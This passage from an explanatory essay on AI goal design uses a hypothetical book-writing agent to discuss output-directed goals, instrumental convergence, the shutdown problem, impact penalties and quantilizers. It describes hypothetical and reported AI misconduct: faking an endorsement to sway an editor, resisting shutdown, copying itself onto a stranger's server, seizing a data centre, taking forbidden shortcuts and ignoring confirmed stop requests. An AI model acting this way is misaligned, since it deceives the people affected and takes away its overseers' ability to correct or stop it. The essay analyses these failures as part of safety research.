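This score depends only on the manuscript. For a system that values funding, the manuscript with paper A scores 100 and the manuscript with paper B scores 500. The system picks the one with paper B, just as it did when we described it as wanting money for B's field. If "output-directed" means only that outputs have scores, the paperclip machine is output-directed too.

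Hubinger agreed with the worry but didn't think the solution was to allow only simple scores. The example supports him, because "A gets 100, B gets 500" is about as simple as a score can be, while a full account of what makes a paper fit a chapter would take pages. He replied that the score must be a function of the output that doesn't depend on the output's consequences. The system can work out how well paper A fits from the paper and the chapter, but to work out $S$ it needs a forecast of what funders will do after publication.

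The reply is correct, but it changes "output-directed" into a description of how the system arrives at its scores. A table of scores doesn't show whether a goal qualifies, because the same numbers could come from reading the chapter or from predicting the funders.

It also matters whether the operator or the system predicts the consequences. An operator may ask for short sentences because they sell books, but the system only measures the sentences, so it won't discover on day 12 that bribing a reviewer sells even more books. A score fixed in advance can still be bad, but the resulting problems are limited to what can go wrong with a text.

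### Predicting consequences without pursuing them

A system can know how the world works without having goals about it, but training might give it such goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Its Predictor estimates the probability of statements, including statements about what the Predictor's own answers would cause. Training must not reward or select the Predictor for the consequences of giving those answers, a requirement the paper calls *consequence-invariance*. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the resulting system can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change doesn't raise its training objective.

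Their formal definition is based on swapping two futures that share the same past and were equally probable beforehand. A predictor is consequence-invariant if swapping the futures throughout swaps its answers in the same way, so that it favours neither future for its own sake. A training objective meets the condition if it gives the same score to a predictor and to its twin, which is the same predictor with the two futures swapped. An objective that gave a higher score for bringing about the first future would fail, because the twin would bring about the second and score lower.

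In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds. Forecasting a rise makes a rise more likely, though the chance always stays between a quarter and three quarters. A Predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast a rise whenever it was below 10 and a fall whenever it was above. Consequence-invariance rules this out because swapping up and down is one of the allowed relabellings, so any push towards 10 needs a matching push towards −10 on the other side of zero. A Predictor could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist.

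Hubinger had noticed a related gap, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the sleep-book system attaches a forecast of its own chances to the manuscript, and the editor takes such forecasts seriously. A forecast of 0.8 makes acceptance 80% likely, and a forecast of 0.3 makes it 30% likely. Both would be accurate, so a system whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer either, yet its choice largely determines whether the book is accepted. Hubinger wasn't very concerned as long as no part of the system was choosing between such prophecies with a hidden purpose. Bengio and colleagues move the choice from the Predictor to the surrounding program, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit.

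The system as a whole can still have a goal that the Predictor lacks. The surrounding program might use the Predictor to estimate how likely the publisher is to accept each version of the book, then submit the version with the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees cover only the Predictor and don't stop people from building it into an agent.

### What behaviour can reveal

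According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an agent's behaviour usually doesn't show what kind of thing it values. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of stepping into the machine. Both explanations fit everything she does. Xu and Hubinger suggest preferring the simpler explanation, but admit that this sometimes fails. For instance, a thermostat is about equally easy to describe as valuing a temperature reading or an internal state.

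In a few artificial cases, an agent's behavior does rule out some goals. If the whole environment is one switch, and an agent flips it at every opportunity, the agent can't be acting on a preference for either position. A reader objected that an agent that valued all states equally might also flip the switch forever. One author conceded this but thought the argument still worked if no two histories had exactly the same value.

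Steven Byrnes gives an everyday example of the triviality objection in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A restaurant customer spends all evening paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about the pizza, but it makes sense if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, has more encouraging results. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that although watching an agent in a single fixed environment can't identify its reward function, an observer who can change how actions lead to results can recover it as fully as theory allows, using only a small, logarithmic number of experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*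 (2021) proves that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. The environments must differ in the right way, and the reward must be the same in both.

We can use the same method on the two papers. In one trial, a funder changes its rules, so that featuring A would now bring in 500 units and featuring B only 100. In a separate trial, a new editor takes over and the chances of acceptance swap, to 0.8 with A and 0.6 with B. The table also includes a system that uses a fixed list of scores someone once copied from the funding forecasts.

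| The system's goal | Original facts | Funding swapped | Acceptance swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the chapter | A | A | A |
| Funding | B | A | B |
| Acceptance | B | B | A |
| Fixed list: A = 100, B = 500 | B | B | B |

Three of the four systems look the same under the original facts, but all four behave differently after the swaps. A system that recalculates $S$ whenever the facts change would match the funding row exactly, so the rewritten goal is the old world-directed goal in new notation. The fixed list started from the same numbers but no longer tracks the funding.

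The swaps also distinguish intended effects from side effects. Choosing A brings A's field 100 units of funding, whether or not that is the system's goal. Kenton and colleagues call this kind of influence incidental. The system that scores fit keeps choosing A when the funding changes, so by their causal test, raising money isn't its goal.

These tests have limits. A system that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the testers would like, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect when someone is evaluating them. A test may also take place before the system has an idea that would change its behaviour. Xu and Hubinger note that an agent that values observations acts just like one that values the environment until it realises that it can fool its own sensors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022)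 extends the positive results to several experts with the same reward in different environments. It also proves that identification can fail when there are exogenous variables, which lie outside the agent's control.

Trials can refute the claim that a goal is purely output-directed, but no finite number of them can prove it. If the system switches papers when only the funding figures change, its goal isn't purely output-directed. If it keeps choosing A, its goal either doesn't include this funding or gives it too little weight to justify losing 0.2 of fit. The goal might still include acceptance by the publisher, the length of the system's own run, or something else that nobody thought to vary.

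To establish what a system's goal is about, someone would have to look at how the system computes its choices. This is easy for the parts that people wrote. If a formula in a file ranks the papers, anyone can check whether it mentions editors. It is much harder for the network. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect that only interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, can show how a language model turns its understanding of the world into predictions. They also say it is very hard to know whether training on human feedback produces a predictive model or an agent optimising for reward, possibly by deception. Bengio and colleagues would rather build the desired property into training from the start, partly because it is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

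### The text and the file

The word "output" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The formal output is the text the system produces, considered as a sequence of characters. The physical output is the file on a disk, which is an arrangement of matter like any other. Similarly, smashing a calculator changes what is on its display, but the result of 17 × 3 is still 51.

A commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that a goal about the physical output is a goal about the world. If the sleep-book system's goal is for a certain file to exist with certain contents, then losing the file next year, whether to deletion or to a fire in the data centre, is a setback. The system therefore has reasons to make copies, restrict who can edit them, and guard against the operator's habit of clearing out old folders. If its goal is instead about the formal output, nothing that happens to the disk after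 the handover affects how well it did.

We must be equally careful about what we compare the output with. Suppose the goal is that every claim in the book matches the system's stored record of the claim's source. The system could achieve this by correcting the book or by editing the record. If the goal is instead that every claim matches the papers as they stood on day 1, editing the record doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues take a similar precaution by training the Predictor on a dataset fixed in advance, which its answers can't alter during the same run.

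Engineers deliberately build something like Xu and Hubinger's boundary into present-day agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a model emits text, including plans and tool requests, and a separate program carries out the requests. The model's formal output is therefore well defined as whatever crosses the interface between the two. But the book's chapters and notes are files that the program manages, on its side of the interface. They count as memory if we take the agent to be the whole system, and as part of the environment if we take it to be only the model.

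A trained network may not preserve the distinction its engineers drew between a goal about its output and a goal about the world. Xu and Hubinger list this among the main problems with their own scheme. An agent is part of its environment, and if it came to see itself that way, it might start to treat a goal about its own decisions as a goal about the world. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* avoids the problem by discussing an idealised predictor, whose utility function has no term for its shutdown button or for anything else beyond the distribution of its next prediction. Interfering with the button would bias its predictions, so by definition it doesn't interfere. The argument is sound for the idealised predictor, but somebody still has to show that a real network is close enough to it.

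A month-long run adds a practical difficulty, because the text the system hands over on day 30 depends on drafts saved to disk on day 5. Even a system whose goal concerns only the formal output needs those drafts to survive until then.

### What "finished" means

The instruction "Finish the book" doesn't specify which kind of goal the system should have. It could mean that the manuscript contains eight chapters that meet certain written standards, which is an output-directed goal because it is about the text. It could also mean that the publisher has accepted the book, which depends on a person's decision. A system with the second goal chooses paper B, even though the instruction never mentioned editors.

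Some readings of a goal sound as if they are about the output but in practice are about the world. "All eight chapters have passed their checks" may refer to the text, or to eight entries in the checking tool's log. "The operator has a finished book" may refer to the operator's beliefs. The prompt that asked a group of agents for a manuscript "ready for submission to a reputable journal" describes a quality of the manuscript. But the rounds of revision ended when a review found no major issues, an event that could happen because the paper was good or because the reviewer missed its problems.

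Xu and Hubinger describe a way to use a reviewer's judgement without making the verdict the target. An agent that chooses each action to win a human overseer's approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. Xu and Hubinger contrast this agent with one that tries to be the decision procedure the overseer would rate most highly. The overseer would give an overtly manipulative procedure a low rating, so the second agent has no direct incentive to tamper, although it may settle on a procedure that only looks safe. The equivalent for the sleep-book system is to aim for a text that would meet the day-1 standards, whatever the checking tool prints on day 30.

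The difference matters most when the system can do something besides write. Suppose it could email the editor an invented endorsement from a famous sleep researcher, raising the chance of acceptance to 0.95 with either paper. The manuscript is the same with or without the email, so both plans score the same under an output-directed goal, and the system has no reason to send the email. A system whose goal is acceptance has a very good reason to send it, and after doing so has no reason to prefer one paper over the other.

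A goal can also be partly about the output and partly about the world. If the system's score is $(1-w)$ times the fit plus $w$ times the chance of acceptance, paper A gets $0.9 - 0.3w$ and paper B gets $0.7 + 0.1w$. The system chooses A if $w$ is below one half. It might send the email at a much lower $w$, because sending it doesn't reduce the fit.

Byrnes proposes a different mixture, such as an AI that rates each plan on whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and whether humans will remain in control throughout, then picks a plan that does well on both. A plan that disempowers people now and restores their power later would fail the second test. Similarly, the sleep-book system could aim for acceptance and also rate its plans on whether they deceive anyone, which would count heavily against the invented endorsement. Byrnes considers it an open question how an AI would learn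 such concepts and what it would do in strange situations where they break down.

The simplest arrangement is to define "finished" by the text and let a person submit the book. In the example, this gives the operator paper A, with a 60% chance of acceptance. A system aiming at acceptance would have offered an 80% chance, or 95% with the email, a difference that matters to an operator whose income depends on accepted books.

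## Why a limited task can still invite unlimited effort

Suppose the operator does define "finished" by the text. By day 30 the system must hand over eight chapters, based on 60 papers, with no failed checks. This goal has an obvious end, but before the system reaches it, a disk could fail, the archive could go offline, or the operator could cancel the run. Almost any month-long goal is easier to achieve if the system is still running at the end of the month.

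The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot whose job is to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Predicting that it won't deliver any coffee if someone switches it off is enough to give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who quotes the line in *The shutdown problem*, shares Soares's worry that agents trained to get around setbacks may come to prevent their own shutdown.

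Philosophers call the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Nick Bostrom defines an instrumental goal as convergent if achieving it would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from this definition. The usual candidates are surviving, gaining resources and information, reasoning better, keeping options open and preserving current goals. All of them would help the sleep-book system. For example, more processors would let it check more drafts, and if the operator switched its goal to the leaflet on jet lag, the book would never appear.

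The idea is older than Russell's robot. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a machine that only plays chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reprints the passage. This behavior would be extreme for a chess program, and whether it occurs depends on how much effort the program puts into winning.

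### What one more precaution is worth

Let $V$ be the value that the system's goal places on a finished book. Suppose the system maximises expected value, which means that it multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and picks the plan with the highest total. If a precaution costs $c$ and raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$, the system takes it whenever

$$(p' - p)\,V > c$$

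Suppose the book has a 0.99 chance of being ready on time, and a second backup would raise this to 0.999. The increase is 0.009, so the system makes the backup if it costs less than $0.009V$. The table continues the example for a book worth $10,000, where each further precaution removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

| Precaution | Chance of a finished book | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|
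| Second backup | From 0.99 to 0.999 | $90 |
| Backup in another country | From 0.999 to 0.9999 | $9 |
| Standby copy of the whole system | From 0.9999 to 0.99999 | $0.90 |

At a 0.99 probability of success, the system can gain at most $0.01V$, so all further precautions together are worth at most $100. A system that weighs the cost of precautions against the value of the book will soon stop taking them.

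If a precaution has no downside under the system's own goal, the system has reason to take it, however little it adds. But that goal may leave out burdens on other people. If it mentions only the book, the system gives no weight to the operator's cloud bill or to the researchers who can't reach the archive because of its constant requests. It also has no reason to save its own time. If all eight chapters pass their checks on day 22 and the system doesn't stop, it has eight days in which it can improve only its confidence that the book is finished.

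A language model doesn't literally do this sum at each step, but it will make the same choices if it reliably prefers a better chance of finishing and gives no weight to anything else.

### The broomstick and the cauldron

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Yudkowsky gives the broomstick a goal that looks as limited as anyone could ask for. It concerns one cauldron and has a deadline of 1pm, and there is nothing to gain from extra water:

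$$U(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1pm in outcome } o \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A full cauldron scores 1, and no outcome can score more. The workshop floods anyway, because the broomstick maximises the *expected* value of $U$, and it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full. Its cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. Statisticians call the relevant principle Cromwell's rule: never assign a probability of exactly 1 to something that could conceivably be false. Another bucket makes a full cauldron very slightly more likely, and so does the one after that. There can be an endless series of plans $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$, each more laborious than the last, with

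$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_3] < \cdots < 1$$

The cap on $U$ limits how good an outcome can be, but not how much effort the broomstick will put into making the best outcome slightly more likely.

Yudkowsky's repair changes the decision rule but not the goal. The broomstick now accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95, carries it out, and does nothing more. Economists call this satisficing. All acceptable plans count equally, so the broomstick has no reason to keep increasing its effort. However, flooding the workshop also has a probability above 0.95 of filling the cauldron, so the rule still permits it. The rule also doesn't specify what the broomstick does after 1pm. Yudkowsky would add separate safeguards against excessive effort and side effects.

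The entry defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The whole system is limited in this way only if its internal processes are too. For example, a broomstick with a modest goal could still contain a component that improves its use of memory "as far as possible". The table applies these conditions to two instructions that an operator might easily treat as the same.

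| Condition | "Write a 60-paper book" | "Write the most complete book possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Success concerns a bounded part of space | Yes, one manuscript | No, a relevant paper could be anywhere |
| Success concerns a limited time | Yes, if the deadline is part of the goal | No, researchers keep publishing |
| Limited effort can satisfy the goal fully | Yes, under a rule that accepts a good enough chance | No, one more paper always helps |
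| Every subprocess is bounded | Only if each step has its own limit | No |

The "most complete" book invites much more effort than the 60-paper book at every stage. Suppose doubling the processors would let the system cover twice as many papers, and the book's value rises in proportion. The added processors are then worth as much as the whole book so far. For the 60-paper book, the same processors might raise the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, which is worth less than a hundredth of the book's value.

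The condition on subprocesses is easy to miss because a system's overall instruction can look harmless. The agents told to revise their paper until a review found no major issues had only one paper to write, but a reviewer that always found some could have kept them revising forever. The limit on retries in Xu and colleagues' survey-writing system is what this condition requires. Arbital's *Limited AGI* extends the requirement to every level of a system's internal organisation. It also warns that more capability and more resources are useful in so many places that designers would have to go through the whole system removing the incentive to seek them.

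### Why a limited goal is still safer

A system with a limited goal has less to gain from conflict. Suppose the sleep-book system could try to seize control of its data centre. If it succeeds, it is certain to finish the book, and if it fails, the operator ends the run before the book is done. The system already has a 99% chance of finishing, so the attempt makes sense only if it is more than 99% likely to work. Now suppose a second system's goal is to produce the most complete book possible, and it would cover 60 papers in a normal run but 60,000 if it controlled the data centre. For that system, the attempt makes sense if the chance of success is more than about one in a thousand.

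This protection depends on how likely the system is to finish its task if it behaves well. If the operator is 90% likely to cancel the book, the chance of finishing without resisting falls to about 10%, and an attempt to resist that is 20% likely to succeed becomes attractive. Limited goals are therefore less reassuring when someone is trying to interfere with them, which is when we most need reassurance. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a much milder version of this pattern, in which blocking the permitted route to completing a task raised agents' use of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points.

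Limited goals are also easier to satisfy. If the system needs a paywalled paper for chapter three, the operator can buy it, and the system then has no reason to get it some other way. No purchase would satisfy a goal that always calls for one more paper. And because a limited task may need only modest powers, people can avoid running a dangerous search at all, as Arbital suggests, rather than run it and hope it returns the right answer.

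A task can also be limited by an end date. David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher known as davidad, followed Russell's line with "You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow," and described a reward with a built-in shutdown timer. Suppose the sleep-book system can earn at most one point a day for 30 days, but loses 300 points if it is still running afterwards. With a 10% chance of staying on, it loses 30 points on average, which is the most it could earn. If some policy could guarantee a shutdown, the best available policy therefore has at least a 90% chance of shutting down on time, and a larger penalty raises this figure.

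The timer gives the system no reason to cooperate before the deadline. Dalrymple's example was a laundry-folding robot with a ten-minute horizon. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But if it could make itself safe from interference in two minutes, it might be willing to lose a fifth of its folding time to avoid a more than 20% chance of early shutdown. The example doesn't settle how much protection a short horizon gives, and 30 days is much longer than ten minutes. The timer can also recreate the broomstick's problem, because a system that isn't quite sure whether it is day 31, or whether it has really switched itself off, may see some value in one more check.

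### What the theorems prove

So far we have assumed that we know the system's goal. A more ambitious version of instrumental convergence claims that we could predict an agent's tendency to seek power while knowing almost nothing about its goals. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove versions of this claim.

Tarsney's unusually general version represents an agent's situation as the set of *lotteries* the agent can bring about. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 60% chance of publication and a 40% chance of rejection. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The draw can assign any values to the outcomes, as long as the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

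In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent that gets more money or computing power, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. Such an agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

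Survival roughly fits this pattern. Once the operator switches off the sleep-book system, the only lottery it can bring about is whatever happens without it. If it keeps running, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other choices as well. Free information fits too, since a system can always ignore an extra paper it has read.

In most real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open, so the result doesn't directly apply. Tarsney extends it to some of these cases. An agent with random goals is still more likely than not to choose the larger set if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one with a margin on every side. Relabelling means swapping the outcomes, so a good chance of publication counts the same as a good chance of rejection. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict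 what most agents will do.

The proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare, because which one is more attractive depends on what the agent wants. With four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving an equal chance of the other three. Another position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/6, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth does better in the first position, where it can rule out the fourth and be certain of a good outcome, than in the second, where its chance of a good outcome is only 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better in the second position, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time.

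An AI system whose goal is to write any adequate 60-paper book can succeed in many ways, so it should mostly seek protection against failure, such as backups, a reliable archive and an operator who doesn't cancel the task. If the goal is instead to write the single most complete book, very few results would meet it, and the system should mostly seek the ability to bring about one of them. Power is useful for both goals, but the kind needed for the first is easier to get and usually less alarming.

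Tarsney expects the results to predict behaviour best for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power helps with nearly every goal. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without it, and a system with a 0.99 chance of finishing its only task is one of these. The results may be relatively uninformative in a crowded world where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

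The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion. As Clark reports it, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later, but guarantee neither. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, and concludes that we should "not give better than even odds" to an agent choosing to promote its survival.

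Clark replies that we don't need a random draw to see the problem when a goal takes time, because being switched off before the work is done lowers the chance of completing it, whatever agents in general are like. This is convincing for the sleep-book system, whose goal we know. But Clark concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size, since an incentive worth $0.90 may never affect anything.

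Even a large incentive to seek power might not lead an AI to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. Showing that it wouldn't hold back requires saying what its other goals are and how much weight they have.

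Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused, for the right moral reasons. I would have been surprised if it hadn't, and a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do on day 14 of a long task.

Other theorems make stronger assumptions. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this in 2023 to agents that learn a goal in training and then meet a new situation. Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that Krakovna and Kramar assume every reward function consistent with good performance in training is equally likely to be the one the agent learned. On that assumption,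 an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino one. Thorstad finds this implausible for present-day models, which learn general concepts such as theft. The objection is a good one, but it concerns typical behaviour and doesn't rule out occasional exceptions.

### Penalising side effects

If the trouble is that the system's goal leaves out costs to everybody else, one remedy is to put them in. Listing every possible harm would be hopeless, so Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a penalty for having a large effect on the world of any kind:

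$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the score on the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact, and $\mu$ sets how much the impact counts. The task score is bounded, and getting close to its maximum is fairly easy. $R$ is unbounded, so no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

To measure impact, they compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. They imagine that the signal that switches it on has a tiny chance of failing to arrive, so that both worlds are possible. One version of the measure describes the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. $R$ is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The variables don't have to be important. They only need to be numerous and varied enough that an AI couldn't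 take over the world without disturbing some of them.

An impact penalty is hard to set for a system that writes books, because a book is supposed to have an impact. Suppose success at the task scores 1 and impacts simply add up. Publishing the book has an impact of 0.02. Secretly copying the system onto a stranger's server has an impact of only 0.0001 and raises the chance of finishing from 0.99 to 0.999. For the penalty to outweigh the benefit of copying, the penalty weight $\mu$ must be above 90 (0.009 / 0.0001). The penalty for publishing the book is then more than 1.8, which exceeds the maximum score of 1, so the system writes nothing.

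Armstrong and Levinstein anticipate this. An operator could start with a very high $\mu$ and lower it until the AI does something useful, but they warn that there may be no setting at which the AI is useful without being dangerous. They suggest exempting the AI's official output from the penalty. The comparison is then between a world in which the AI wrote this book and one in which a random text generator happened to produce an identical book. The book's own effects cancel out, so the operator can set $\mu$ as high as necessary to discourage the copying.

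The exemption leaves the content of the book unrestricted, which the paper says can still be very dangerous. An output-directed goal helps here because it gives the system no reason to exaggerate findings for effect. During a month-long run, such a goal might still call for precautions outside the text, and the penalty discourages these. But the penalty also discourages useful actions, such as emailing a researcher to ask why a journal retracted a study. The email changes what the researcher does that afternoon, and the exemption doesn't cover emails.

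They list other weaknesses. The AI calculates $R$ with its own probability estimates, so an AI that could change how it makes those estimates might change what counts as impact. Many AIs could also have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. For example, a hundred thousand machine-written books about sleep would affect the book trade, even though one hardly would.

### Choosing from the better plans

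Another remedy is to limit how hard the system optimises. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those people would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

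For example, suppose that in two of 1,000 plans human authors might follow for the sleep book, the author fakes an endorsement from a famous researcher. Both plans score well because the endorsement impresses the publisher. A maximiser chooses the best plan, which may well be one of these. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses at random from the best 100 plans, so it fakes an endorsement at most 2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the human authors.

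That factor of ten is a general limit. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability that the baseline picks plan $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm the plan does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer drops all but the top fraction $q$ and scales up the probabilities of the remaining plans so that they add up to 1. Its probability $Q(a)$ of choosing any plan is therefore at most $\gamma(a)/q$, and its expected harm is

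$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

With $q = 0.1$ the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's, and with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harms are. *Explained simply*, a discussion of the idea, considers this the most important part of Taylor's work. It argues that if we have a policy we know to be safe but can't describe what could go wrong, quantilizing is the best way to improve on the policy while keeping the risk within a fixed multiple. It also notes that quantilizing resembles a common practice in training language models on human feedback, which is to penalise them for moving too far from the original model.

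This would make the book writer's strangest precautions very rare, since human authors make backups but hardly ever take over a data centre to protect a manuscript. MIRI notes another advantage over ordinary satisficers, which might build a maximiser to do their work because it would certainly produce an acceptable result. A quantilizer would seldom do this if few people in its baseline would.

The method protects much less well against faults that are common in the baseline. If 100 of the 1,000 human plans exaggerate the findings, and exaggeration raises the score, those plans might fill the whole top tenth. The quantilizer would then exaggerate every time, while staying within its limit of ten times the human rate. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to hope that this won't happen too often, because people may forget to penalise a rare failure but ought to remember the mistakes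 they often make themselves. I'm not sure this holds in popular science publishing.

The problem is more serious in a month-long run, because the sleep-book system makes hundreds of decisions and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the system quantilizes each decision separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular series of ten choices can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as in the baseline. A harm that requires ten unusual choices in a row could go from one chance in ten billion to a near certainty, even though no single step looked very strange.

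The operator could instead have the system quantilize once, over whole plans for the month. This restores the factor of ten, but the plans must include responses to events such as the retraction on day 14, and someone has to supply a realistic distribution of such plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data. A language model could produce a thousand plans for a book, but the guarantee would then be relative to the model's distribution of plans, which may differ from what authors actually do.

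### Indifference to running time

Thornley's remedy addresses only the coffee problem. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it is shut down will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. If it prefers what it expects from shutdown, it will try to get someone to press the button, or press it itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about these results and has no objection to tampering with the button itself.

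Thorstad questions whether this describes an agent that cares about what people ask of it. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system could prefer finishing the book to stopping, but prefer to stop when asked. Thorstad adds that a request to stop may itself be evidence that carrying on would do harm. These are reasonable hopes, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some present-day agents kept working after confirming that a stop request was genuine.

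Thornley would rather train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The sleep-book system would prefer a 30-day run that produced eight good chapters to one that produced seven. It would have no preference between a 20-day run and a 30-day run, however many chapters each produced. When it can affect the length, it should choose roughly at random. Clark acknowledges that the argument that any lasting goal creates a reason to weaken human control does not apply to an agent with such gaps in its preferences, because the argument depends on the agent being able to compare all outcomes.

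As Thorstad describes it, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents trained to collect coins in a simulated grid, where moving onto a certain square extends the game. They scored each agent's policy $\pi$ in two ways. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_{l} \Pr(L = l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(L = l \mid \pi)$$

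*Usefulness* compares the coins $C$ that the agent collects with the most it could have expected to collect in a game of the same length, where $\pi_l^*$ is the best policy for length $l$:

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_{l} \Pr(L = l \mid \pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(C \mid L = l)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l^*}(C \mid L = l)}$$

With a reward designed for the purpose, the agents learned to score close to the maximum on both measures. It wasn't obvious beforehand that training could produce this behaviour even in a simple setting, but a grid with coins in it is much simpler than a month of writing.

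Thorstad's main objection is that the usefulness score hides a drawback. Suppose the sleep-book run ends on day 20 unless the system extends it to day 30. The system can complete at most five chapters in 20 days or eight in 30.

| How often it extends the run | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average number of chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |

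All three systems get the maximum usefulness score, because each writes as much as it can in the time it ends up with. But the neutral system delivers an unfinished book half the time. If the longer run allowed 800 chapters, the system would still extend its run only half the time, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

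For the sleep book, the operator could avoid most of this drawback by fixing the length of the run and keeping the power to extend it. The training would then matter only if the system found some other way to keep itself running. A system that doesn't care how long it runs could be as likely to escape as to obey if both were equally easy, so the safety argument relies on resisting shutdown usually taking some effort. That effort would leave less for the book at every possible length, and the system would gain nothing it cares about by resisting.

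This removes only the incentive to stay switched on. Within a 30-day run, the system still prefers eight chapters to seven and a 0.999 chance of finishing to 0.99, so it has the same reasons as before to occupy extra processors or overload the archive with requests.

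## Short horizons: what myopia rules out and what it does not
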